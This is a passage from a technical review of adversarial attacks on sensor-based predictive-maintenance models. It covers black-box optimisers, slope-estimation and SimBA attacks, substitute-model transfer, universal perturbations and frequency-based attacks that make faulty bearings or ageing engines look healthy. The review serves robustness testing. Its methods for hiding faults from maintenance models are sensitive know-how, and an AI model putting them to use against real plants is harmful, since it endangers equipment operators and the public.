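HERO replaces the genetic algorithm with artificial rabbits optimisation (ARO), which Wang, Cao and colleagues introduced in 2022. Each "rabbit" is one candidate window. In every generation, a rabbit either explores through "detour foraging" or refines through "random hiding". Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023) restate the equations in *Vibration State Identification of Hydraulic Units Based on Improved Artificial Rabbits Optimization*, which shares three of the original paper's five authors.

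An "energy factor" picks the move:

A(t) = 4(1 − t/T) ln(1/r),

where t is the generation, T the total number of generations and r a fresh random number between 0 and 1. If A is above 1 the rabbit forages, and otherwise it hides. HERO makes the threshold adjustable. With the threshold at 1, the chance of foraging works out at exp(−1/(4(1 − t/T))), which is 78% at the start, 61% halfway through and 8% after nine-tenths of the run. Over the whole search, about half the moves are of each kind.

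A foraging rabbit i picks another rabbit j at random and proposes

v_i = x_j + L·c·(x_i − x_j) + round(0.5(0.05 + r₁))·n₁.

Here c is a random list of 0s and 1s, one for each value in the window, and r₁ is a random number between 0 and 1. L is a step length, unrelated to HERO's score. Where c is 0, the new window copies rabbit j. Where c is 1, it takes a point on the line through the two rabbits' values. Suppose rabbit i has changed two readings by 0.02 and −0.01, rabbit j has changed them by −0.03 and 0.03, L is 0.5, and c is 1 for the first reading only. The new changes are −0.03 + 0.5 × 0.05 = −0.005 for the first reading and 0.03 for the second. This move closely resembles the genetic algorithm's crossover.

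The step length is L = (e − e^{((t−1)/T)²})·sin(2πr₂), where r₂ is another random number. Its maximum size falls from 1.72 in the first generation to almost 0 in the last. *Parameter extraction of proton exchange membrane fuel cell*, which applies ARO to fuel cells, gives the same formula.

The last term in the foraging equation adds noise, but rounding makes it 0 unless r₁ exceeds 0.95, so only one foraging move in twenty gets any. The noise, n₁, is drawn from a standard normal distribution, so it is usually far larger than the limit of 0.03 on changes to the rescaled sensor data. A widely available implementation, *Source code for mealpy.swarm_based.ARO* (Thieu, 2022), adds the same draw to every value. After HERO's limits cut the result back, nearly all such moves would produce one of two windows, with every reading either raised or lowered by 0.03. If HERO leaves this term unchanged,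 it uses several hundred queries per seed on those two windows.

A hiding rabbit stays near its own position. It digs an imaginary burrow at b_i = x_i + H·g·x_i, where g is a second random list of 0s and 1s and H a random factor, and then moves to

v_i = x_i + L·c·(r₄·b_i − x_i),

with r₄ between 0 and 1. Everything on the right is a multiple of x_i, so hiding simply multiplies the selected readings by some factor. That makes the move depend on where zero lies. On standardised data, zero is the sensor's average. With L = 0.5, r₄ = 0.6 and H = 0, the factor is 0.8. A reading 2 standard deviations above average would drop to 1.6, which HERO then limits to 1.97. A reading of 0.05 would drop to 0.04, and a reading of exactly zero cannot move at all. Sensors that happen to sit near their average therefore get much less of a test from this move. Foraging does not have the problem, because it uses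 only differences between rabbits.

In the original algorithm, each rabbit then compares its old and new positions and keeps the better one. HERO's published procedure instead replaces every candidate with its new version, even if the new version is worse. It limits each value to within ε of the seed and to the sensor's physical range, and returns the best member of the final population, so a better candidate from an earlier generation could be lost.

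### What 30,000 queries mean

Thieu's code queries the model once per rabbit per generation, so HERO's 100 generations of 300 candidates take 30,000 queries per seed.

A HERO search of 30,000 queries takes 50 minutes on a copy of the model in a data centre, at a tenth of a second per answer, and less if the service accepts all 300 candidates of a generation at once. The search is impractical on a live plant. If each new six-minute reading from the fuel cell allowed one query, it would take 3,000 hours, or 125 days, about three times as long as the stack's durability test. Even at the raw recording rate of roughly one point every 29 seconds, it would take ten days. The machine would also age during the search, so the tester would no longer be searching around the same record. HERO therefore needs an offline copy or a fast interface that accepts stored windows.

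### Following estimated slopes

Unlike population methods, zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) uses the fact that a neural network's output usually changes smoothly. "Zeroth-order" means that it uses only a function's values, not its derivatives. The tester estimates the slope for each input value by finite differences, moves every value a small step in the harmful direction, resets any that have gone beyond ε, and repeats the process from the new window.

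Estimating a full set of two-sided slopes for a turbofan window takes 840 queries, so HERO's query budget would allow 35 rounds. Whether 35 rounds are enough depends on how strongly the model's response curves inside the permitted region.

### One direction at a time

SimBA, short for "simple black-box attack", tries small steps directly instead of estimating the slope. The tester prepares a list of directions, each a pattern of changes across the window, and picks one at random. If adding a small step in that direction makes the prediction worse, the tester keeps the step. If not, the tester tries subtracting it. If neither helps, the tester leaves the window unchanged and moves on to the next direction. Each direction takes one or two queries. The directions are perpendicular to each other, so later steps never cancel earlier ones.

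The choice of direction affects how much a step of a given length changes the prediction. A point-wise direction changes a single reading. A low-frequency direction changes the whole window in a slow wave, or, at the lowest frequency, by a constant shift like that of a sensor that has drifted out of calibration. A wavelet direction raises one stretch of readings and lowers the next, so it has a location and a width. Suppose a step has length 0.05 and the window holds 128 readings. The point-wise step moves one reading by 0.05. The constant shift moves every reading by about 0.0044, but if all these changes affect the prediction the same way, their combined effect is about eleven times that of the point-wise step. If the effects have mixed signs, they mostly cancel.

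The linear model with 420 weights, where the worst change raises the estimate by 12.6 cycles, shows what these methods gain from structure.

| Method | Queries | Rise in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random windows, keep the best | 30,000 | about 1.5 cycles |
| One-sided slopes, then one full step | 421 | 12.6 cycles |
| SimBA, one reading at a time in steps of 0.03 | about 630 | 12.6 cycles |

A population search starts little better than a random search, because the best of 300 random candidates raises the estimate by about 1 cycle. It then improves by recombining candidates, but the formulas do not give the rate of improvement.

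The example favors the slope methods because its model is linear, unlike a real network. Slope methods also do worse when outputs are rounded, since rounding can hide the effect of a small step. Population searches work better when the response has many jumps or separate peaks. SimBA needs each output before it can choose its next step, while a population search can submit a whole generation at once. These are good reasons to accept the extra work of a population search, but the tester should first check whether they apply.

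### The test on time-series foundation models

*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests ZOO and SimBA on six foundation models, which learn from a large collection of time series from many fields and then forecast new ones without further training. The eight datasets cover energy, traffic, weather, cloud computing, births and sales. None records machines running to failure, so the results are only indirect evidence about RUL models.

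The models took 128 past readings as input and forecast the next stretch of readings. The researchers measured damage as the increase in forecast error divided by the error before the attack, so a value of 1 means the error doubled. They compared SimBA with projected gradient descent (PGD), which needs white-box access, and averaged the results over several limits on the size of the change. The ranges below span the eight datasets.

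| Model | PGD (white-box) | SimBA (outputs only) |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | not applicable | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | not applicable | 0.52 to 2.50 |

Gradient attacks do severe damage to TimesFM, while the black-box attack SimBA does only a fraction as much, so a tester with black-box access alone would badly underestimate how fragile that model is. On TimeMoE, however, SimBA did more harm than PGD, a gradient attack, on all eight datasets, in one case ten times as much. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TimeMoE's design, which routes each input through a few of many sub-networks, disrupts the gradient. Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort their inputs into bins, which makes ordinary gradients useless, yet SimBA still raised their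 errors. An owner with full access to a model therefore has a reason to run a black-box search too, since the model may resist gradient attacks only because its gradients are unusable.

Among SimBA's directions, wavelets did best, followed by point-wise changes and then low-frequency waves. ZOO came last of the three methods. That ranking is less reliable than it looks because the methods had unequal budgets. PGD ran for 300 iterations, SimBA's number of iterations varied with the set of directions, and ZOO had 500 queries. ZOO needs two queries to measure each slope, so it could measure only 250 slopes, fewer than two for each of the 128 readings, and its search had barely begun.

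The permitted changes were also large. The researchers set each limit by multiplying the variance of the input by a value from 0.25 to 1. On standardised data with a variance of 1, the smallest limit is 0.25, more than eight times the 0.03 that HERO used on the fuel-cell model.

The readings closest to the forecast were consistently the most sensitive, so a tester with few queries could limit changes to the last quarter of the window. An intruder who can change only new readings has access to exactly that part. Attacks also did more damage on longer windows. When PGD could alter half the readings, lengthening the input from 128 to 512 raised the forecast error more than sevenfold.

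Zhang and colleagues also tried to steer forecasts towards a chosen shape. For a gradual drift away from the original forecast, SimBA closed 59% of the gap to the target for TimesFM and 46% for TimeMoE, but only 4% for UniTS. When they tried to shift just one part of the forecast, it ended up further from the target than before in 22 of 24 cases. The drift is more worrying for maintenance because an upward drift in a fuel cell's forecast voltage postpones the date at which the voltage is forecast to cross the end-of-life threshold.

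### Does HERO's search converge?

Hu and colleagues state that ARO converges to the globally optimal adversarial example. They rely on a 1981 theorem by Solis and Wets with two conditions. The best score must never get worse from one generation to the next, and the search must not be able to miss any region of positive volume for ever. In symbols, for every such region B,

∏_{g=0}^{∞} [1 − μ_g(B)] = 0,

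where μ_g(B) is the probability that generation g samples B. If both conditions hold, the probability that the search has come close to the optimum approaches 1 as the number of generations goes to infinity.

The theorem gives no convergence rate, and HERO stops after 100 generations. Plain random search meets both of the theorem's conditions, so the guarantee is little reason to prefer HERO. If random search draws windows uniformly and keeps the best, its score never worsens, and the probability that g draws all miss a region filling a share p of the space is (1 − p)^g, which shrinks to 0 as g grows. Yet on the linear model, random search finds about 1.5 of the possible 12.6 cycles in 30,000 queries. A single draw has a one in 10⁴²⁰ chance of placing all 420 readings in the most harmful tenth of their ranges.

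It is also doubtful that HERO meets the conditions. Its published procedure can lose its best candidate, which violates the first condition, but the tester can easily fix this by storing the best window found so far. The second condition is harder to meet. In Thieu's code, each move applies the same handful of random numbers to all the selected readings, so from any given population the next generation can reach only thin slices of a 420-dimensional space. If the candidates have all clustered together, large regions may stay out of reach. Hu and colleagues mention adding diversity at intervals, which could help, but they do not show that it satisfies the condition.

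Experience with ARO supports this. Cao and colleagues, who include its inventors, describe it as slow to converge, low in accuracy and easily trapped in local optima. Wang, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Improved multi-strategy artificial rabbits optimization for solving global optimization problems*, add that the population loses much of its diversity late in the run. Both groups were proposing improved versions, so they had a motive to find fault with the original, but inventors seldom exaggerate the defects of their own method.

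### Is it cheaper than a genetic algorithm?

HERO's other theoretical claim is that ARO is faster than a genetic algorithm. With n candidates, G generations and m values per window, Hu and colleagues count 2Gnm + 2Gn + n operations for a genetic algorithm and Gnm + Gn + n for ARO. The genetic algorithm needs more because it both crosses and mutates each candidate, while ARO applies only one update, either foraging or hiding. For 300 candidates, 100 generations and 420 values, the totals are 25.3 million and 12.6 million.

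The two totals differ by a factor of two. Both grow in proportion to Gnm, so this ratio stays the same as the problem gets bigger, and in the paper's notation, which ignores constant factors, the totals are identical. The count also treats a query as a single operation, although running a deep network on a window takes far more work than shuffling 420 numbers. Both algorithms query the model about once per new candidate, so when the model takes most of the time, they should take nearly the same time with equal populations and equal numbers of generations. Any large difference in measured speed must come from something else, such as the code or the stopping rule.

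### The quarrel over animal metaphors

*The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (Kůdela, 2023) mentions a catalogue of more than 250 nature-inspired optimisers and argues that many perform well because of a flaw in the usual tests. Of the 13 test functions Kůdela examined, eight have their best point at zero, in the centre of the search space, and four have it close by, so a method that drifts towards the centre will appear to perform very well on them.

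To expose this, Kůdela shifted each function by a tenth of its range and ran 90 methods on both versions, with 30 variables and up to 50,000 evaluations. An unbiased method should do about equally well on both. He counted a method as biased if its error after the shift was on average more than ten times its error before, and 47 of the 90 were biased by this measure. The ratio was 1.02 for the standard genetic algorithm and about ten million for artificial ecosystem-based optimisation, which Hu and colleagues cite in support of their convergence argument.

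*Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (2026) found the same effect in a more practical setting. An optimiser modelled on Harris's hawks ranked first on centred 30-variable functions, but last after the researchers shifted and rotated them. It ranked in the lower half on three real engineering problems. *A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020) had already recommended shifted test functions for this reason.

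Kůdela did not test ARO, so the charge is unproven for that algorithm. There are still grounds for suspicion, because its hiding move rescales readings around zero and three of its inventors also created the ecosystem algorithm. The inventors' own code page, *Artificial Rabbits Optimization (ARO)* (Zhao, 2022), offers results on 23 benchmark functions and five engineering design problems as evidence of its quality. Those 23 functions probably include Kůdela's 13, since Cao and colleagues describe a set of 23 that begins with the same mix of seven single-peaked and six many-peaked functions. There is no reason to expect the harmful windows in HERO to lie near zero, so success on such functions is little evidence of how well ARO will find them.

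In *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics*, Vermetten, Doerr and colleagues (2024) argue that dismissing a metaphor-based method for its presentation is counterproductive. They tested 294 implementations on 24 functions with equal budgets, and some beat well-established baselines. Cuckoo search performed well, though other researchers had shown it to be an older method under a new name. Many implementations did worse than random search, which on one function beat more than 30% of the implementations. Implementations of supposedly the same algorithm also gave widely different results. ARO could have the same problem, because the factor H shrinks over the run in Cao and colleagues' equations but grows in Thieu's code.

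Vermetten and colleagues also found that the methods that did best with the maximum of 10,000 evaluations per variable were often not the ones that did best with 50 or 100. HERO's 30,000 queries on a window of 420 values would be about 71 per value, which is near the bottom of that range. The largest problems Vermetten and colleagues tested had only 20 variables, and performance already fell steeply as the number of variables grew.

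It is still unclear whether ARO is a good choice for sensor windows, because Hu and colleagues compare HERO with HDA but report no runs of random search, ZOO or SimBA on the fuel-cell model. An owner with an offline copy could make that comparison in a few days by running every method on the same 50 seeds, with budgets of 500, 5,000 and 30,000 queries, and recording the largest error each one finds. The comparison should include random search to show whether the other methods choose queries better than chance.

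## Attacking through a substitute model

A tester who cannot send thousands of queries to a model can train a substitute to do the same job and attack that instead. The tester knows the substitute's parameters and can therefore use any white-box method on it. The tester then feeds the altered inputs to the target model and hopes they mislead it too, an effect researchers call transfer.

### Training and attacking the substitute

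The tester first collects sensor records from similar machines and trains the substitute to diagnose the same faults or predict the same remaining life. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, defines the next step as finding

δ = argmax_{‖z‖ ≤ ε} L(f′(x + z), y).

Here f′ is the substitute, x the original window, y its true value, L the loss and z any change within the limit ε. The tester finds the change δ that most increases the substitute's loss and submits x + δ to the target, f. According to the benchmark, such inputs can mislead a network of a very different design, as long as both networks solve the same task.

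Calculating δ takes no queries to the target, but the tester still needs one query per altered window to find out whether the attack worked. Checking a pool of 10,000 windows would take 10,000 queries, a third of what HERO uses on a single seed. An intruder who cannot see the predictions can still attack, but won't know whether the attack succeeded.

The linear model with 420 weights of +1 or −1 shows how good the substitute has to be. With the target's own gradient, the worst change of 0.03 per reading raises the estimate by 12.6 cycles. If the substitute has the right sign for 60% of the weights, 252 changes push the estimate up and 168 push it down, for a net rise of 84 × 0.03, or about 2.5 cycles. With 75% of the signs right, the net rise is 6.3 cycles. Even the poorer substitute shifts the estimate about four times as much as typical random noise does.

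Two models trained on data from the same kind of machine are likely to agree on whether raising an input raises or lowers the estimate of remaining life, at least for many inputs. If a certain temperature rises as engines wear, any accurate model has to lower its estimate when that temperature goes up.

Suitable training data can be hard to find, though, especially for an RUL model, which needs records that run to failure, and these are rare. *RES-HD* (2022), a study of attacks on fault-diagnosis models, describes the substitute as a model that emulates the target. The most direct way to build one is to label the training data with the target's own predictions. This doesn't require records that run to failure, but it takes one query per record. The substitute also learns some of the target's mistakes, which should help the attack.

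### Transfer between turbofan models

Mode and Hoque gave an early demonstration on engines. They trained a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and a gated recurrent unit network (GRU) on FD001, the simplest C-MAPSS subset. A CNN slides small filters along the window, and a GRU is a simpler variant of the LSTM. They tested on the 37 engines with at least 150 cycles of data, because the models predict better with a longer history. The GRU's root mean square error (RMSE), a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors, was 7.62 cycles on the full test set and 5.77 on the 37 engines.

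They set ε to 0.3 and ran the single-step and iterative gradient methods, using 100 steps of 0.003 for the iterative one. They report that, with full access to each model, the single-step attack raised the RMSE of the CNN, LSTM and GRU by 231%, 234% and 194% respectively, and the iterative attack raised it by 394%, 451% and 446%. They then gave each model the adversarial inputs generated from the other two.

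| Substitute | Target | RMSE before | After single-step attack | After iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | LSTM | 5.83 | 17.76 | 28.45 |
| CNN | GRU | 5.77 | 12.23 | 24.12 |
| LSTM | CNN | 7.92 | 18.23 | 31.13 |
| LSTM | GRU | 5.77 | 11.33 | 18.65 |
| GRU | CNN | 7.92 | 16.22 | 30.45 |
| GRU | LSTM | 5.83 | 10.89 | 19.52 |

Adversarial inputs generated using the CNN raised the GRU's error from 5.77 to 24.12. An iterative attack directly on the GRU increases its error by 446%, which would bring it to about 31.5. The transferred attack therefore caused roughly 70% of that increase without using the GRU's gradients.

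That share is uncertain. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Enabled Industry 4.0 Prognostics* (Mode, 2020), a master's thesis on the same experiments, gives every one of these percentages as exactly 100 points lower. The paper probably gave the new error as a percentage of the old one and called it an increase. If so, the direct attack raised the GRU's error to only 25.7, and the transferred attack did over 90% as much damage. The paper also describes a rise from 125 to 250 in one engine's estimate as a 20% increase, so its percentages should be read with care in any case. The thesis also gives a different error for the transferred attack, 27.12, which would mean that the substitute's gradients were more harmful than the GRU's own.

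It is also unclear which model in each pair was the substitute. The published grid labels each row with a model and its usual error, and the text describes the row model as the substitute, as the table above does. Mode repeated the experiment on lithium-ion batteries, where a direct iterative attack raised the GRU's error from 139 cycles to about 245. If the rows are the substitutes, inputs transferred from the CNN raised it to 298, so the transferred attack was, strangely, stronger than the direct one. If the rows are the targets, the transferred figure is 243, just below the direct one. For the engines, reading the rows as targets would change the GRU's reported error on inputs transferred from the CNN from 24.12 to 30.45. The main finding holds under either reading, because every transferred iterative attack in the engine paper at least tripled the target's error.

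*Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based Prognostics* (Basak, Rathore and colleagues, 2021) reused the trained LSTM and GRU and scaled every sensor to run from 0 to 1. Mode and Hoque presumably used the same scale, because a trained network needs inputs on the scale it learned from. Their ε of 0.3 would then permit a large change, letting every reading move by 30% of its full range. Mode and Hoque call such changes stealthy because the altered readings often stay within the sensor's normal limits, but a jump of that size between two flights could still look odd to an engineer.

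### How small a change can be

In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of PHM algorithms*, Yan, Yang and Qiu (2021) used far smaller changes but had full access to the model. At GE Research, they trained a CNN on 35-cycle windows of data from 21 sensors in the third C-MAPSS subset, then attacked it with the iterative method. The limits below are in standard deviations, and the RMSE is the square root of the published mean squared error.

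| Largest change to a reading | Mean squared error | RMSE in cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 242.93 | 15.6 |
| 0.025 | 421.05 | 20.5 |
| 0.045 | 876.89 | 29.6 |
| 0.065 | 1,504.13 | 38.8 |

Their second target was a fault detector for the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 52 measurements. An LSTM predicts the next readings, and the detector raises an alarm when the real ones differ too much from the forecast. The attack raises this difference for normal operation and lowers it for faults, causing both false alarms and missed faults. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty sample gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal one. It fell from 0.94 to 0.88 with input changes of only 0.00025, and to 0.62 with changes of 0.035, where 0.5 would be guessing. The LSTM takes in 120 time steps, or 6,240 values per window, so an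 attack can combine many tiny changes.

Yan and colleagues did not test transfer, so we cannot tell from their results whether a substitute would find changes this small. A transferred attack is weaker where the two models' gradients differ, and a tester may need a larger ε to compensate.

### One change for every window

The attacks described so far calculate a new change for every window. A universal perturbation is a single change that misleads the model on most of the inputs the attacker adds it to. It first appeared in work on images, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how to build one by accumulating changes over many inputs.

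Basak and colleagues adapted the idea to turbofans and aimed it specifically at late predictions. They look for a change U, with no value larger than ε, such that

P( f(X + U) > (1 + α)Y ) ≥ R,

where X is a window, Y its true remaining life, α the required overestimate and R the share of windows to mislead. They set α to 0.1 and R to 0.99. Their algorithm starts with U at zero and goes through the training windows one by one:

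1. Add U to the window and check whether the model already overestimates its remaining life by more than 10%. If it does, go to the next window.
2. If it does not, follow the gradient of the loss to find the smallest extra change that would push the estimate over that line.
3. Add the extra change to U and cut back any value that exceeds ε.

The algorithm shuffles the windows after each pass. It stops after three passes, or earlier if U misleads the model on 99% of the windows. In the second step, the search must be able to move against the gradient of the loss, because following it further lowers any estimate that is already too low.

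With ε at 0.01, or 1% of each sensor's range, the change made on one network worked almost as well on the other.

| Target | Change made on | Windows overestimated by more than 10% | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | none | 28.4% | 14.7% |
| LSTM | LSTM | 86.9% | 48.3% |
| LSTM | GRU | 85.1% | 46.7% |
| GRU | none | 20.9% | 13.6% |
| GRU | GRU | 81.5% | 43.9% |
| GRU | LSTM | 81.3% | 44.2% |

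This is stronger evidence of transfer than Mode and Hoque's, because the change is about a thirtieth of the size and pushes the estimate in the dangerous direction. A universal change should also transfer well. A single change that causes errors on thousands of windows has to exploit something the model does everywhere, such as treating a slightly lower temperature as less wear, and another model trained for the same task probably does that too.

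The success rates slightly overstate the attack's effect. More than a fifth of the windows met the criterion before the attack altered them. The criterion is also very easy to meet near the end of an engine's life. With 10 cycles left, an estimate of 11.1 counts as a success. Basak and colleagues chose a relative threshold because they considered even a small overestimate dangerous at that stage, but one extra cycle is well within an ordinary model's error.

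They also argue that universal perturbations suit real-time attacks, since the attacker can compute U in advance and needs no continuous access to the data. However, only someone who can rewrite the whole window just before it enters the model could apply U every time. U holds a separate value for each of 80 cycles and 14 sensors, so each reading needs a different change every time the window moves forward, and an intruder at the sensor cannot go back to adjust old readings. An intruder there would have to add a constant offset to each sensor's readings, which leaves only 14 numbers to choose and would look like poor calibration.

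A constant offset is worth trying because real sensors drift. The tester can compute one offset on the substitute model, add it to every stored window and count the late predictions, which takes only one query per window.

### Moving a vibration signal towards another fault

In bearing diagnosis, attackers can try to improve transfer by also altering the frequencies in the vibration signal. Engineers identify bearing faults largely from these frequencies, which depend on the bearing and not on the network that analyses the signal. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) therefore reasoned, in *Black-box adversarial examples via frequency distortion against fault diagnosis systems*, that altering them should mislead models of any design. They call their method the frequency information-based transfer attack (FITA).

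FITA begins by splitting every labelled signal into its frequencies with a Fourier transform and averaging the spectra for each condition: normal, ball fault, inner-ring fault and outer-ring fault. For a signal x with true condition y, it then picks another condition c and combines two losses. The first is the substitute's ordinary classification loss. The second compares spectra:

L_tp = max( ‖F − φ_y‖² − ‖F − φ_c‖² + ξ, 0 ).

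Here F is the spectrum of the altered signal, φ_y and φ_c are the average spectra of the two conditions, and ξ is a small margin, set to 1. The loss grows as the signal's spectrum moves away from its true condition and towards the other one. Researchers call this a triplet loss because it involves three items. At each step FITA updates the change δ by

δ ← Π_ε[ δ + α∇(L_ce + βL_tp) ],

where L_ce is the classification loss, α the step size and β the weight of the spectral loss. Π_ε cuts the change back to the limit. Lee and colleagues used ten steps with ε = 0.1, α = 0.02 and β = 100, on signals that they had scaled to run from −1 to 1.

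Taken literally, the triplet loss would often have no effect at first. Suppose a signal's squared distance is 3 from its own condition and 10 from the other. The bracket then equals 3 − 10 + 1 = −6, so the loss is 0 and so is its gradient. Researchers normally minimise a triplet loss to train a network, and the cut-off at zero stops the loss from pushing the conditions further apart once they are far enough apart. FITA maximises the loss, so the cut-off applies at the start. In the experiments, raising β steadily increased the damage, so the spectral term clearly had some effect. Either the code differs from the formula or the classification loss soon moves signals past the cut-off.

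Lee and colleagues tested six architectures, using each as the substitute for the other five. They used the Case Western Reserve University data and a new set from a Dongguk University rig with three bearings whose vibrations mix. Each signal had 2,048 readings, covering about 0.043 seconds in the first set and 0.2 seconds in the second. The attack could aim for any wrong condition in the "random" scenario. In the "targeted" scenario, it aimed for a specific one, for example to make a faulty bearing look normal.

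They report that FITA lowered the models' scores by about 13 percentage points more than existing methods on the first data set and 19 more on the second. Their score is the macro-averaged F1, which combines missed faults and false alarms for each condition and runs from 0 to 1. The gain depends heavily on the comparison, however. One of the four rival methods, an image attack called TIM, barely worked on vibration signals and makes the average rival look weak. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a tougher opponent. Averaging the published scores over all 30 pairs of models gives these results, where a lower score means a more harmful attack:

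| Data and scenario | PGD | FITA |
|---|---|---|
| Case Western, random | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Case Western, targeted | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Dongguk, random | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Dongguk, targeted | 0.74 | 0.57 |

FITA has a clear advantage when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, but almost none on the Dongguk data when any wrong answer will do. Targeted attacks matter more for safety, and FITA was especially good at making faulty bearings look normal. On the Case Western data, its altered signals had the normal state's peaks at about 4.2 and 8.4 kilohertz, while PGD's did not, so an engineer who checked the spectrum would be less likely to notice the FITA attack.

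The average on the Dongguk data combines very different results for individual pairs of substitute and target models. When the substitute was WDCNN, a convolutional network designed for noisy bearing signals, and the target was a temporal convolutional network, PGD left the target's score at 0.80 and FITA cut it to 0.46. With an LSTM-based substitute and a GRU-based target, PGD cut the score to 0.00 and FITA only to 0.34. PGD was also more effective for that pair on the Case Western data in the random scenario, where the target scored 0.09 under PGD and 0.19 under FITA.

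This is probably because the two networks have similar designs. Each combines a recurrent part with a convolutional one, and the recurrent parts work in similar ways. An attack that fits the substitute's gradients as closely as possible therefore also fits the target's, while FITA fits them less closely in order to change the spectrum. A tester who doesn't know the target's design can try both attacks, which takes two queries per signal.

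Some target models resisted almost every attack. On the Case Western data, WDCNN never scored below 0.78 under FITA in the random scenario, whichever substitute Lee and colleagues used. Its first layer has unusually wide filters, which may average out many small changes before they reach the rest of the network.

### When the substitute is poor

All these substitutes were trained on large, clean, labelled data sets. A plant's own records may contain only a few faults, some of them mislabelled, and a model trained on such records will misplace the boundaries between faults.

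*Robust Adversarial Attacks on Imperfect Deep Neural Networks in Fault Classification* (2024) deals with this problem. An ordinary attack pushes the signal away from its true label, which makes little sense if the substitute already has the label wrong. Suppose a bearing has a ball fault and the substitute classifies it as an inner-ring fault. The unaltered signal already counts as a successful attack on the substitute, but the target may classify it correctly.

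The paper's method replaces the single push with a series of targeted attacks. It first evaluates the network and computes a confidence score for its classifications. It then uses this score and the signal's predicted probabilities to choose which wrong labels to target and in what order, and tries each in turn with gradient steps. The paper reports better results than existing attacks on a benchmark and on an industrial case. Targeting labels that the substitute classifies well is a sensible way to use a weak model, though it cannot help with a fault missing from the tester's records.

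With a poor substitute, it also matters when the attacker stops altering the input. In *RES-HD*, the attacker sends an altered input to the targets once the substitute misclassifies it. If a target's decision boundary lies a little further out, that target still classifies the input correctly. A tester can avoid some of these failures by continuing until the change reaches ε, even if the substitute misclassifies the input sooner.

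### Shared training data

Mode and Hoque trained the substitute and the target on the same FD001 records. Basak and colleagues attacked two of the same trained models, and Lee and colleagues describe no separate training data for their substitutes. The substitutes and targets in these experiments therefore differ in design but were probably trained on data from the same machines, with the same scaling and the same faults. A real outside attacker would seldom have data that matched the target's so closely.

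How much this inflates the results depends on what the attacks exploit. If they exploit the physics of wear, such as the way temperatures rise in an ageing engine, then a substitute trained on data from different engines should yield nearly the same changes. But networks also pick up accidental patterns in their training records, and two networks trained on the same records can share them. An attack that relies on those patterns would transfer well in the laboratory but poorly to a model trained on a supplier's own data. The near-identical results for universal perturbations fit either explanation.

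Researchers could settle much of this with public data. They could train a target on 50 of FD001's 100 training engines, then train one substitute on the same 50, another on the remaining 50, and a third on FD004, which has an extra fault type and more operating conditions. They would use each substitute to craft attacks on the same test windows with the same ε. If attack success dropped sharply from the first substitute to the second, that would mean the published results depend on shared records. If it dropped only with the third, that would mean an attacker can use data from any engine of the right type, so operators could not rely on keeping their training data secret.

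Lee and colleagues already had the data to run this test on bearings. Both of their bearing data sets contain the same four conditions, so a substitute trained on data from one rig could be used to attack a model trained on data from the other, after resampling to allow for the different recording rates. The fuel-cell data allow only a crude version of the test, with the target trained on one stack and the substitute on the other.

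A plant that buys its model from a supplier falls between these cases. Its engineers have records from the machines that the model monitors, but the supplier may have trained it on other customers' machines. If attacks built on the engineers' substitute succeed, they have found real errors in the target model, which they can confirm with one query per window. If the attacks fail, the engineers cannot tell from that result alone whether the target is robust or the substitute is a bad match. They can still add the failed windows to the first generation of a query-based search, which then starts from better guesses than random noise.

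## Keeping altered sensor data physically possible

In both query-based and substitute-model attacks, the limit ε keeps each altered reading close to a real one. But the readings in a window can still be physically impossible in combination, such as when they show a pump that is switched off but running at full speed. A model's failure on such a window may never occur in service, and a simple plausibility check could expose an intruder who sent it. Testers therefore add constraints, the weakest of which apply to each reading separately. Stronger constraints link different sensors, successive readings and overlapping windows.

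### HERO's clamp

HERO uses a clamp, which moves any value outside its limits back to the nearest limit. For variable i at time step t,

C(x̃_t^i) = l_i if x̃_t^i < l_i; u_i if x̃_t^i > u_i; x̃_t^i otherwise.

Here x̃_t^i is the altered value, and l_i and u_i are the variable's lower and upper limits. If the limits for a temperature are 50 and 75 °C, proposed values of 48, 60 and 80 become 50, 60 and 75. HERO clamps every candidate in every generation, just after limiting each change to at most ε. Clamping takes no queries, but it can move a reading by more than ε if the seed lies outside the limits.

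The formula contains one variable at one time step, so it cannot detect inconsistencies between readings. The fuel-cell stack has five cells in series, and their voltages add up to the stack voltage. Hu and colleagues give the initial stack voltage as 3.325 V, or 0.665 V per cell if all five are equal. If the readings match at first and the search raises every cell voltage by 1 mV and lowers the reported stack voltage by 1 mV, the cell voltages will add up to 6 mV more than the reported stack voltage.

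| Reading | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Each cell | 0.665 V | 0.666 V |
| Sum of the five cells | 3.325 V | 3.330 V |
| Reported stack voltage | 3.325 V | 3.324 V |
| Disagreement | 0 mV | 6 mV |

All six readings are still well within their ranges, so the clamp changes nothing, but the total now differs from the sum by 6 mV.

HERO's published table of constrained variables is not enough to check whether an altered stack voltage still equals the sum of the cell voltages. The fuel-cell data include a column for each cell, but the table lists only nine variables, which include the stack voltage but not the individual cells. The table also includes the current but omits the current density, which is the current divided by the cell area. A model that takes only the nine variables as input could not detect a mismatch, but plant software that records every column could. The tester therefore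 needs the plant's full records to check the sum.

### Relations between sensors

The voltage sum is a linear relation. Flows at a pipe junction and currents at a branching wire obey similar ones. *ConAML* (2020), a study of attacks on cyber-physical systems, uses three current meters as its example and writes such relations as a matrix. If M is the list of readings, Φ the matrix of coefficients and b a list of fixed totals, the real readings satisfy ΦM = b. The altered readings must satisfy Φ(M + δ) = b, so the change δ has to satisfy

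Φδ = 0.

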